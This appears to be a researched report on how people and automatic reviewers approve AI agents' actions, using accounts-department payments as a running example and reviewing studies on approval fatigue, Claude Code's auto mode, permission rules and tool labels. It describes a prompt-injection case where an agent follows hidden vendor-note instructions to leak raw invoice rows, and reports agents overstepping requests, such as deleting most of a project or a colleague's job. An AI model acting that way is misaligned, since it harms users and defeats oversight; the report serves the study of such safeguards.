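An approval can specify the exact amount and payee and still leave out much of what the customer wanted. An agent told to buy running shoes in size 42 could buy size 40 from the right shop at the right price. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the businesses involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

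### Approving a step, a plan or a class of actions

A single yes can cover one action, a whole plan or every action of a certain kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) uses this breadth as one of six features for comparing the approval systems of different agents. Payment law has a counterpart for each level:

| What the yes covers | Example from the accounts department | Counterpart in payment law | Main weakness |
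|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Pay 300 euros to Hartmann's account | A code for one amount and one payee | The approver gets many questions and may not see how the steps connect |
| A plan | Pay these 12 invoices | A code for a batch of payments | The agent may meet something that the plan did not foresee |
| A class of actions | Pay any Hartmann invoice up to 500 euros until the end of the year | A list of trusted payees, or a series of equal payments to one payee | Nobody looks at the individual payment |

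Approving a plan lets a person see the steps together, but the plan has to be specific. Under article 5, the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the article does not mention each payee's share. If a batch pays 300 euros to one supplier and 30,000 to another, swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the payees unchanged. An agent's plan should therefore list the amount for each payee.

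A plan such as "pay every invoice that matches its order" doesn't specify individual payments, because nobody knows yet which invoices will match. In practice, approving it gives standing approval to a class of actions. The agent could instead match the invoices first and then ask someone to approve the resulting list. If another invoice arrived later, the agent would ask for approval of that invoice alone.

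Standing approvals save the most time, and payment law allows them within limits. A payer must authenticate to create or change a list of trusted payees. The provider may then allow payments to those payees without asking for authentication again. For a series of equal payments to one payee, the payer must authenticate when setting up or changing the series and for the first payment.

AWS recommends similar limits for agents. Each standing approval should cover a specific command, type of input or resource, and the company should be able to audit and revoke it. Riskier actions should be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at regular intervals. AWS advises against approving all future uses of a tool without restricting its inputs, because this removes human oversight from everything the tool can do.

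Agent products offer widely varying permission options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tests five commercial agents. Some proposals let users choose "Always", "Once" or "Never", as on a phone, and two turn a user's decision into a rule for later requests. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's chat mode in May and June 2026, it asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. They could not set any permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

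A person's approval of one action is weak evidence that they would approve every action of that kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn to stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. But even after 20 harmless searches, the next one might contain an employee's salary. A user who clicks yes without reading would also train the software to stop asking. Standing approval is safer as a separate choice, with its limits written out.

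### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Each step an agent takes can look acceptable and the result can still be something the user ruled out. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to email the file to the auditor.

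The user has allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver who sees the exact request would have little reason to refuse it, because the problem is visible only in the file's history.

An explicit request doesn't always count as approval. If the director writes "send report.csv to the auditor", the request specifies the file and the recipient, but not the contents of a file that the agent has just made. The request can replace a further approval only if the director knows what the file contains.

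A limit on total payments catches small payments that add up, but it would not help with the auditor's file, because the harm there comes from what the agent copied.

Hossain and colleagues propose the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen supported by a program that monitors the agent. The monitor records each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor marks it as possibly containing material from every input used to create it. If report.csv draws on the invoice rows, the monitor keeps a record of that connection even if the agent renames or copies the file.

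Before an important action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's original restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the records are incomplete, unknown. A file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check both what went into the file and how the agent made it.

The approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word and the exact action. Just above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the records that support this statement. The approver has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, because the screen does not show this.

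### Comparing four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's restrictions. The first screen, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log, organised by their consequence.

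| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

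Ledger users did no better than log users at catching violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Each group approved 7 of 30 such actions. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

People approved slightly fewer legitimate actions as the screens became more detailed. With the error rate and costs from the earlier payment examples and the approval rates from the study, replacing the plain prompt with the ledger adds about 2.46 euros to the cost of each payment, nearly all of it from extra refusals. The ledger also stops more wrong payments, which makes it worth using once the possible loss exceeds about 1,600 euros. The true figure could be quite different, because people who rarely see a bad action may approve and refuse at different rates than volunteers who see one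 half the time.

The ledger also depends on the monitor being right, since a confident but false statement could mislead the approver. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues then let it block actions by agents built on two small language models. With blocking, the number of attacks in which the agents carried out forbidden actions fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240.

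Without the comparison to the user's own restriction, the monitor caught only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that an email contains financial data is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the user said "totals only".

When the monitor had an incomplete record of what the agent did, it caught only 51 of those 80 violations. It also blocked every action it classified as unknown, so the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. For example, if the monitor had no record of how the agent made report.csv, a clerk could open the file and look for raw invoice rows before deciding.

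## How well people review what agents ask them to approve

The payment examples so far have mostly assumed that the approver stops 90% of wrong payments. Experiments from 2026 found much lower catch rates.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking, can affect even the first request of the day. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions, builds up over time. Part of this decline is habituation, a weaker response to something the person has seen many times, and part may be ordinary tiredness. Rest should help with tiredness, but reducing habituation may require fewer similar requests or a screen that looks different when the stakes are high.

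### Watching machines before AI agents

Companies automate industrial plants because the control system does the job better than the operators, and then ask the operators to check that the system is working. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person can't watch for more than about half an hour a display where very little happens, so people are bad at noticing rare faults. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to check a computer that is used because human judgement isn't good enough, since the person checking has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

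The second problem is milder in the accounts department, because a clerk can compare the account number on an invoice with the one on record. A programmer asked to approve a long command may have no idea what it will do. The first problem affects both, since nearly everything they see is fine and they can click "yes" without taking in the request. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy down a number without taking it in.

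*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not solve this. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the machine did not point out and to follow its advice when it is wrong. It affects both beginners and experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. A memo telling approvers to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much. A second approver may share the first one's bias, especially if both see the same screen.

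Browser warnings are a closer precedent, because they interrupt people to ask whether to go ahead. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Most users heeded most of the warnings, although laboratory studies had given the impression that people ignore them. In the standard versions of the browsers, users continued past only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's.

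Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, were the exception, and users continued past 70% of them. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software were correct, but certificate warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a website's setup, so users may have learned that they could usually ignore them. Agents' requests are similar because most of the actions they ask people to approve are harmless.

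False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because Firefox users continued past only 33% of certificate warnings. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a website, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suggest that repetition may have made Chrome's users less attentive, though the two warnings also differed in design.

Extra clicks did not seem to make people reconsider. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who clicked twice also clicked a third time. Asking "Are you sure?" after each agent request may therefore do little. Explanations behind a link are no better, since Chrome users opened the help text on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

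### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approving agents' actions. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and answer its requests for permission. The testers knew they were being evaluated but thought the study was about coding, not approvals. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it could not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

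The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

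If either the automatic reviewer or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who saw every request would have raised the share stopped by just over half a percentage point, because the testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

Human testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change.

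Real developers may do better than these testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had a similar weakness. Akhawe and Felt report that 55% to 80% of participants in two such studies continued past a Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% of users who saw a slightly newer version of the warning in ordinary browsing. In one of the two studies, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task.

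Other features of the experiment may have helped the testers do better than real approvers would. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a forged invoice is designed to look ordinary.

The comparison is also incomplete, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the automatic reviewer stopped in this experiment. Those figures matter because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Anthropic also makes the automatic reviewer, and it published the result while explaining why it was turning that reviewer on by default. But the gap is very large. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, their rate would be about 41%, less than half the automatic reviewer's.

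Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work. Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often approval fails overall.

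### What people do with everyday requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions, and it suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 0.5% of the accounts agent's payments were wrong, a perfect approver would still approve 99.5% of the payments.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. This may mean that people read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The figure shows that people often say no when asked about the direction of the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a long plan.

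Many users no longer review some commands because they have approved them in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow every use of a program such as Python. The second kind of rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as the first, because a Python script can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

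Interviews help explain why. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. One interviewee said that approving every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

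In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own behaviour.

About 77% of the respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges more carefully than other requests. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that a company can't ask about everything and rely on approvers to slow down for the sensitive requests. Someone who is clicking quickly may not notice that a request is risky, and so won't know to read it more carefully.

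*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports about agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do, with a few reports involving both. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

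These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely write about a request they correctly refused. But the harm can last. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable.

The 31 unclear requests also show that attention isn't enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so the approver would have to read and understand it to know what they were approving. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that instead holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows the user which files changed, and lets them accept or discard the changes at the end. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the files were safe only if the user noticed the problem before accepting the changes.

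With this approach, people approve the results once instead of approving many commands. It suits file changes, which software can undo, but not leaks, so the system still asks for approval before an agent opens sensitive files.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people tire of answering approval questions, they could decide most of them beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport and sending a message to a roommate. Eleven of the actions were part of the task. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or read the user's private messages.

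The participants used one of three designs:

- **Case by case:** they approved or refused every action.
- **Automatic review:** a model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories went ahead.

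| | Case by case | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions about overreach that people answered with yes | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, with a 95% range from 8.1 to 32.1. The estimated gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either. Participants who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who decided case by case.

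The rules were weak mainly because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, a person had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically.

Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any useful action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know this when they wrote their rules, and "ask" must have looked like a cautious compromise. But "ask" postpones the decision until a moment when the same person is busier.

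It is unclear why people in this group said yes so often. Those most opposed to an action could choose "never" and skip the question, leaving more willing people to answer it. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, 60% of overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not test this, but participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

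Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad that it offered. But a wrong payment doesn't benefit the company, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use rules than of how many harmful actions they would miss. The day was also simulated, so no real messages or money were at risk.

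An accounts department could avoid some of these problems by writing narrower rules. "Ask before spending" covers both routine and suspicious bills, so the clerk has to decide each time. With a rule like "Pay known suppliers up to 500 euros, and refuse any payment to an account that is not on record", the department decides many cases in advance. Yan suggests that software could show people examples of what each rule would cover and estimate how many questions it would leave for later.

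### The payment examples with lower catch rates

Lower catch rates change the results of the earlier payment examples. As before, 0.5% of payments are wrong, each question costs 1 euro, and the approver never refuses a good payment, but the table adds the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment:

| Catch rate | Average saving on a 300-euro payment | Average saving on a 30,000-euro payment | Loss at which asking breaks even |
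|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (earlier assumption) | 1.35 euros | 135 euros | 222 euros |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.20 euros | 20.40 euros | 1,471 euros |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | 0.08 euros | 7.50 euros | 4,000 euros |

At the two lower catch rates, asking about a 300-euro payment costs more than it saves. Asking about a 30,000-euro payment is still worthwhile, but it offers far less protection than the company might think. Without approval, the expected loss on each such payment is 150 euros, and an approver who catches 5% of wrong payments reduces it only to 142.50 euros. The company therefore also needs other protection, such as software that compares the account number with the supplier's record.

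If the approver also refuses 1% of good payments, and each refusal costs the company 40 euros, the break-even point rises further, to about 2,060 euros at a catch rate of 13.6% and about 5,590 euros at 5%.

These figures only illustrate the effect of a low catch rate, because the testers reviewed commands rather than payments. A clerk who sees the account numbers side by side might catch many more mistakes.

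This calculation may also overstate the cost of asking. It assumes the approver spends two minutes on each question, but someone who catches only 5% of bad actions probably spends less. At 30 euros an hour, a five-second click costs about 4 cents, which is less than the 8 cents it saves on a 300-euro payment. If quick clicks had no other drawback, a company might as well ask about nearly everything.

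### Whether needless questions weaken review

Quick clicks also do harm if each one makes the approver less attentive to the next request. Suppose an approver answers questions about fifty 300-euro payments and then one about a 30,000-euro payment, and the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5%, as it may have in Anthropic's experiment. On average, the fifty questions about small payments together prevent 8.25 euros of losses and the question about the large one prevents 7.50 euros, for a total of 15.75 euros.

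If the company asks only about the large payment, the approver is fresh and catches 17% of wrong ones, which prevents an average of 25.50 euros in losses. The company asks 50 fewer questions and prevents almost 10 euros more in losses, not counting the time saved. On these numbers, each question about a small payment reduces the losses prevented on the large one by 36 cents, which is more than the question could save on the small payment.

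The argument depends on the approval requests causing the decline, and Anthropic's experiment alone can't establish that. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random among the requests. If the command appeared after a certain time, testers who clicked quickly would have answered more requests by then, and they may have been less careful from the start. Even with random placement, testers late in a session might have been less careful because they were tired from the coding or eager to finish.

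Other evidence has similar gaps. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than rarer ones. The researchers interpret this as warning fatigue, but people may also have had better reasons to ignore the common error. The practitioners who said repetition had made them careless may be wrong about why they behaved that way.

A proper test of the effect of repetition has to compare people who have seen many requests with similar people who have seen few. In *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier pop-up experiment of theirs lacked this comparison. Every participant saw many repetitions, so the researchers could not measure the effect of repetition itself.

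In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue". The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see a message that looked like a real browser warning in place of either the first notice or the fifteenth, after they had already dismissed 14.

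People who had dismissed the notices paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to choose the safe option. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notices. To check whether people were just tired, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and tested whether they reacted to it more slowly after 15 pictures than after one. The researchers concluded that fatigue did not explain the effect, and that habituation to the notices had carried over to a warning people had never seen before.

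People were randomly assigned, so this is good evidence that routine messages can weaken the response to an important one. The effect could be stronger for agent requests, because a harmless request and a dangerous one often appear in the same box with the same buttons. It could also be weaker, because the notices in the experiment required no decision. People had only ten seconds for each picture and the whole task took about five minutes, so the experiment can't show how much a day of approving payments would lower a clerk's catch rate.

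A later paper under the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that also found this carry-over. It can happen even when people consciously know the difference between a warning and an ordinary notice. Making warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the problem. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) describes an earlier study of how people get used to warnings over a week, in which slight changes in appearance led people to heed them 20 percent more of the time.

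A company could apply this to its approval screens. If a payment of 300 euros takes one click, a payment of 30,000 euros could open a different screen, where the approver has to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the company's records. Unlike an extra click on the same button, this step would look different from a routine approval and make the approver look up the detail that a fraudster is most likely to change.

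Yan's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from asking fewer questions. Removing eight easy questions out of 18 did not make people noticeably better at the hard ones. The automatic-review group, which answered the remaining 10, approved slightly more of the overreach than people who answered all 18, though the difference could be due to chance. Eighteen questions may also be too few to wear anyone out, or people may have relaxed because they knew a model was checking some of the actions.

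The rarity of unsafe requests may matter as much as repetition. In Hossain and colleagues' test of the ledger screen, half of the requests were unsafe, and people stopped 45% of the unsafe ones even with the plainest screen. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, stopped it 13.6% of the time. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the lower rate for the rarer danger is what we would expect from Bainbridge's point about rare faults.

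Asking only about sensitive actions would make bad requests a larger share of what the approver sees, but they would still be rare. If an accounts department reviews ten large payments a week and 0.5% of them are wrong, the approver will see a wrong one about once every 20 weeks, and in between will get used to saying yes. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for rare faults. In the accounts department, software could highlight a changed account number on the approval screen so that the approver does not have to spot it unaided.

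A company can also measure what share of bad requests its approvers catch, much as Anthropic did, by inserting test requests that can't run even if approved. It should keep these tests rare and tell approvers afterwards which requests were tests. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the machine. Similarly, an approver who suspects that every odd invoice is a test may stop investigating the real ones.

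## Who decides when to ask: fixed rules, automatic reviewers or the agent

A company that wants people to approve only sensitive actions must identify those actions before they run. It can write fixed rules, such as "ask about every payment above 10,000 euros", have an automatic reviewer judge each action, or rely on the agent to stop and ask. These methods differ in how well the company can predict which actions will reach a person, which dangers they can detect, and how often they let a bad action through or stop a good one.

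### Rules about tools, amounts and destinations

A fixed rule checks the agent's request against a pattern and produces the same result whenever the pattern matches. The pattern can be a tool's name, an input such as the amount of a payment, or a destination such as a website. This makes fixed rules the most predictable of the three methods. The accounts department can test its 10,000-euro rule before the agent starts work, and the rule will hold a 30,000-euro payment even if the invoice looks genuine.

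A fixed rule covers only the cases its author thought to include. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, a rule about an input has no effect when the model leaves that input out. Suppose a banking tool pays in euros unless the request names another currency. A rule that requires approval for payments with the currency "EUR" would miss every euro payment that leaves the currency out.

Claude Code lets users write rules that deny an action or ask for approval based on a single input, but not rules that allow an action on that basis. One harmless input doesn't show that the rest of the request is safe. For example, a 300-euro payment is routine only if the account number is also right.

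A rule can restrict Claude Code's web tool to certain sites, but an agent that can run general commands can use them to open any site. For a firmer limit, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and websites any command can reach.

A request may not show whether the agent has authority to make it. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in exactly the same action, but the agent had authority for it in only one. Three language models were given only the tool, the target and the inputs. They almost always failed on pairs that depended on how much the user had delegated, or on whether someone could verify the chain of authority. A fixed rule that uses the same three things must also fail on these pairs, because it gives identical requests identical answers. For example, a rule about email can't distinguish a report.csv that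 holds only totals from one that holds raw invoice rows, unless the software also records how the agent made the file.

### Labels from the makers of tools

An agent may have hundreds of tools, and few companies will write a rule for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets toolmakers attach labels that describe what a tool does. Rules can then refer to the labels, for instance by asking about every destructive tool. The project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four such labels:

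| Label | What it tells the agent's software | What the software should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | The tool may change things |
| Destructive | Whether its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding to it | It may destroy something |
| Idempotent | Whether the agent can safely repeat the same request | Repeating it may do harm |
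| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with anything outside a closed system | It does |

The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool that only reads invoices would cause needless approval requests. But many toolmakers leave the labels out, and some agent software doesn't apply the defaults strictly.

The labels can also be false, because nothing in the protocol prevents a toolmaker from marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, calls every label a hint and says that software should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted source. When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use a label that can't be trusted.

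If software relies on a tool's label to decide whether to ask for approval, a false "destructive" label causes at worst an unnecessary question, but a false "read-only" label makes the software skip a necessary one. A company can therefore let any toolmaker's label add a question, but let only trusted toolmakers' labels remove one.

Even a truthful "read-only" label doesn't show whether a tool could help leak data. The project gives the example of a tool that searches emails, whose risk depends on what other tools the agent has. It suggests rules that combine labels, such as blocking open-world tools once the agent has read private data.

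### Letting a model label the tools

A company that doesn't trust the toolmakers could have a language model label each tool from its description. Yan tested this separately from the experiment on people's own rules. Three people independently labelled 120 tools by what they do (such as read, send, delete or spend), how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect anyone besides the user. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

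The model matched people's main action label for 90% of the unseen tools, but their full set of labels for only 69%. The full set matters because a tool can do several things. If a tool cancels bookings and charges a fee, a model that labels it only "delete" has the main action right, but a rule about spending won't apply. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary mix.

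Yan also simulated how these errors would affect a rule that always blocks certain tools. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending the model's low-confidence labels to a person reduced the missed tools from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. Its confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools.

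The labels weren't always stable either. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, while ten clear tools always received the same ones. Yan's software stores each label after the first run, so its behaviour is at least consistent and a person needs to correct the labels only once. An accounts department with 30 tools could check them all in an afternoon, although checking the descriptions won't reveal anything a tool does that its description leaves out.

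### How auto mode reviews actions

An automatic reviewer looks at the particular action and at what the user asked for, so it can judge requests that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code sorts actions before its reviewer sees them:

1. Reading and searching files pass freely, as does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
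2. Changes to files inside the project also pass, because programmers keep earlier versions and can look over the changes later.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. The reviewer checks the action against more than 20 block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it.

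When the automatic reviewer blocks an action, Anthropic's Claude Code normally returns the refusal and a reason to the agent rather than to a person. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the program if nobody is present. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because it timed out, Claude Code denies the action.

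In auto mode, the reviewer mostly replaces the human approver instead of deciding when to ask one. Users who want to decide certain actions themselves can write "ask" rules, which auto mode still follows. The reviewer should never approve certain other actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outsider. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

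### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer in March 2026 on actions from its own employees' sessions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the employee's request. In one of Anthropic's examples of such overreach, someone asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

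With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the change's shared history. The reviewer would accept the request as consent because it was on the same subject. An accounts reviewer would make the same mistake if it treated "Pay Hartmann's invoice today" as approval of whatever account number the agent had found. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits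 outweighed its drawbacks.

Ordinary actions vastly outnumber bad ones, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is overreach. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten bad ones and 40 of the good ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to retry after a mistaken block.

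An automatic reviewer could also select which actions a person checks. With the same numbers, a person who saw only the blocked actions would answer about 48 questions instead of 10,000, and one in six would concern real overreach instead of one in 1,000. People are bad at noticing rare faults, so this might make their review much better. The two bad actions that the automatic reviewer missed would still go ahead without anyone seeing them.

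Whether a reviewer that misses 17% is good enough depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says it is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Few people seem to review that carefully, since the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In recent versions, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or organisation has chosen another mode in their settings. Administrators no longer have to approve auto mode before their teams can use it, but they can turn it off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

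### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, and "serious" meant at least 7, the level of damage to a live system. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

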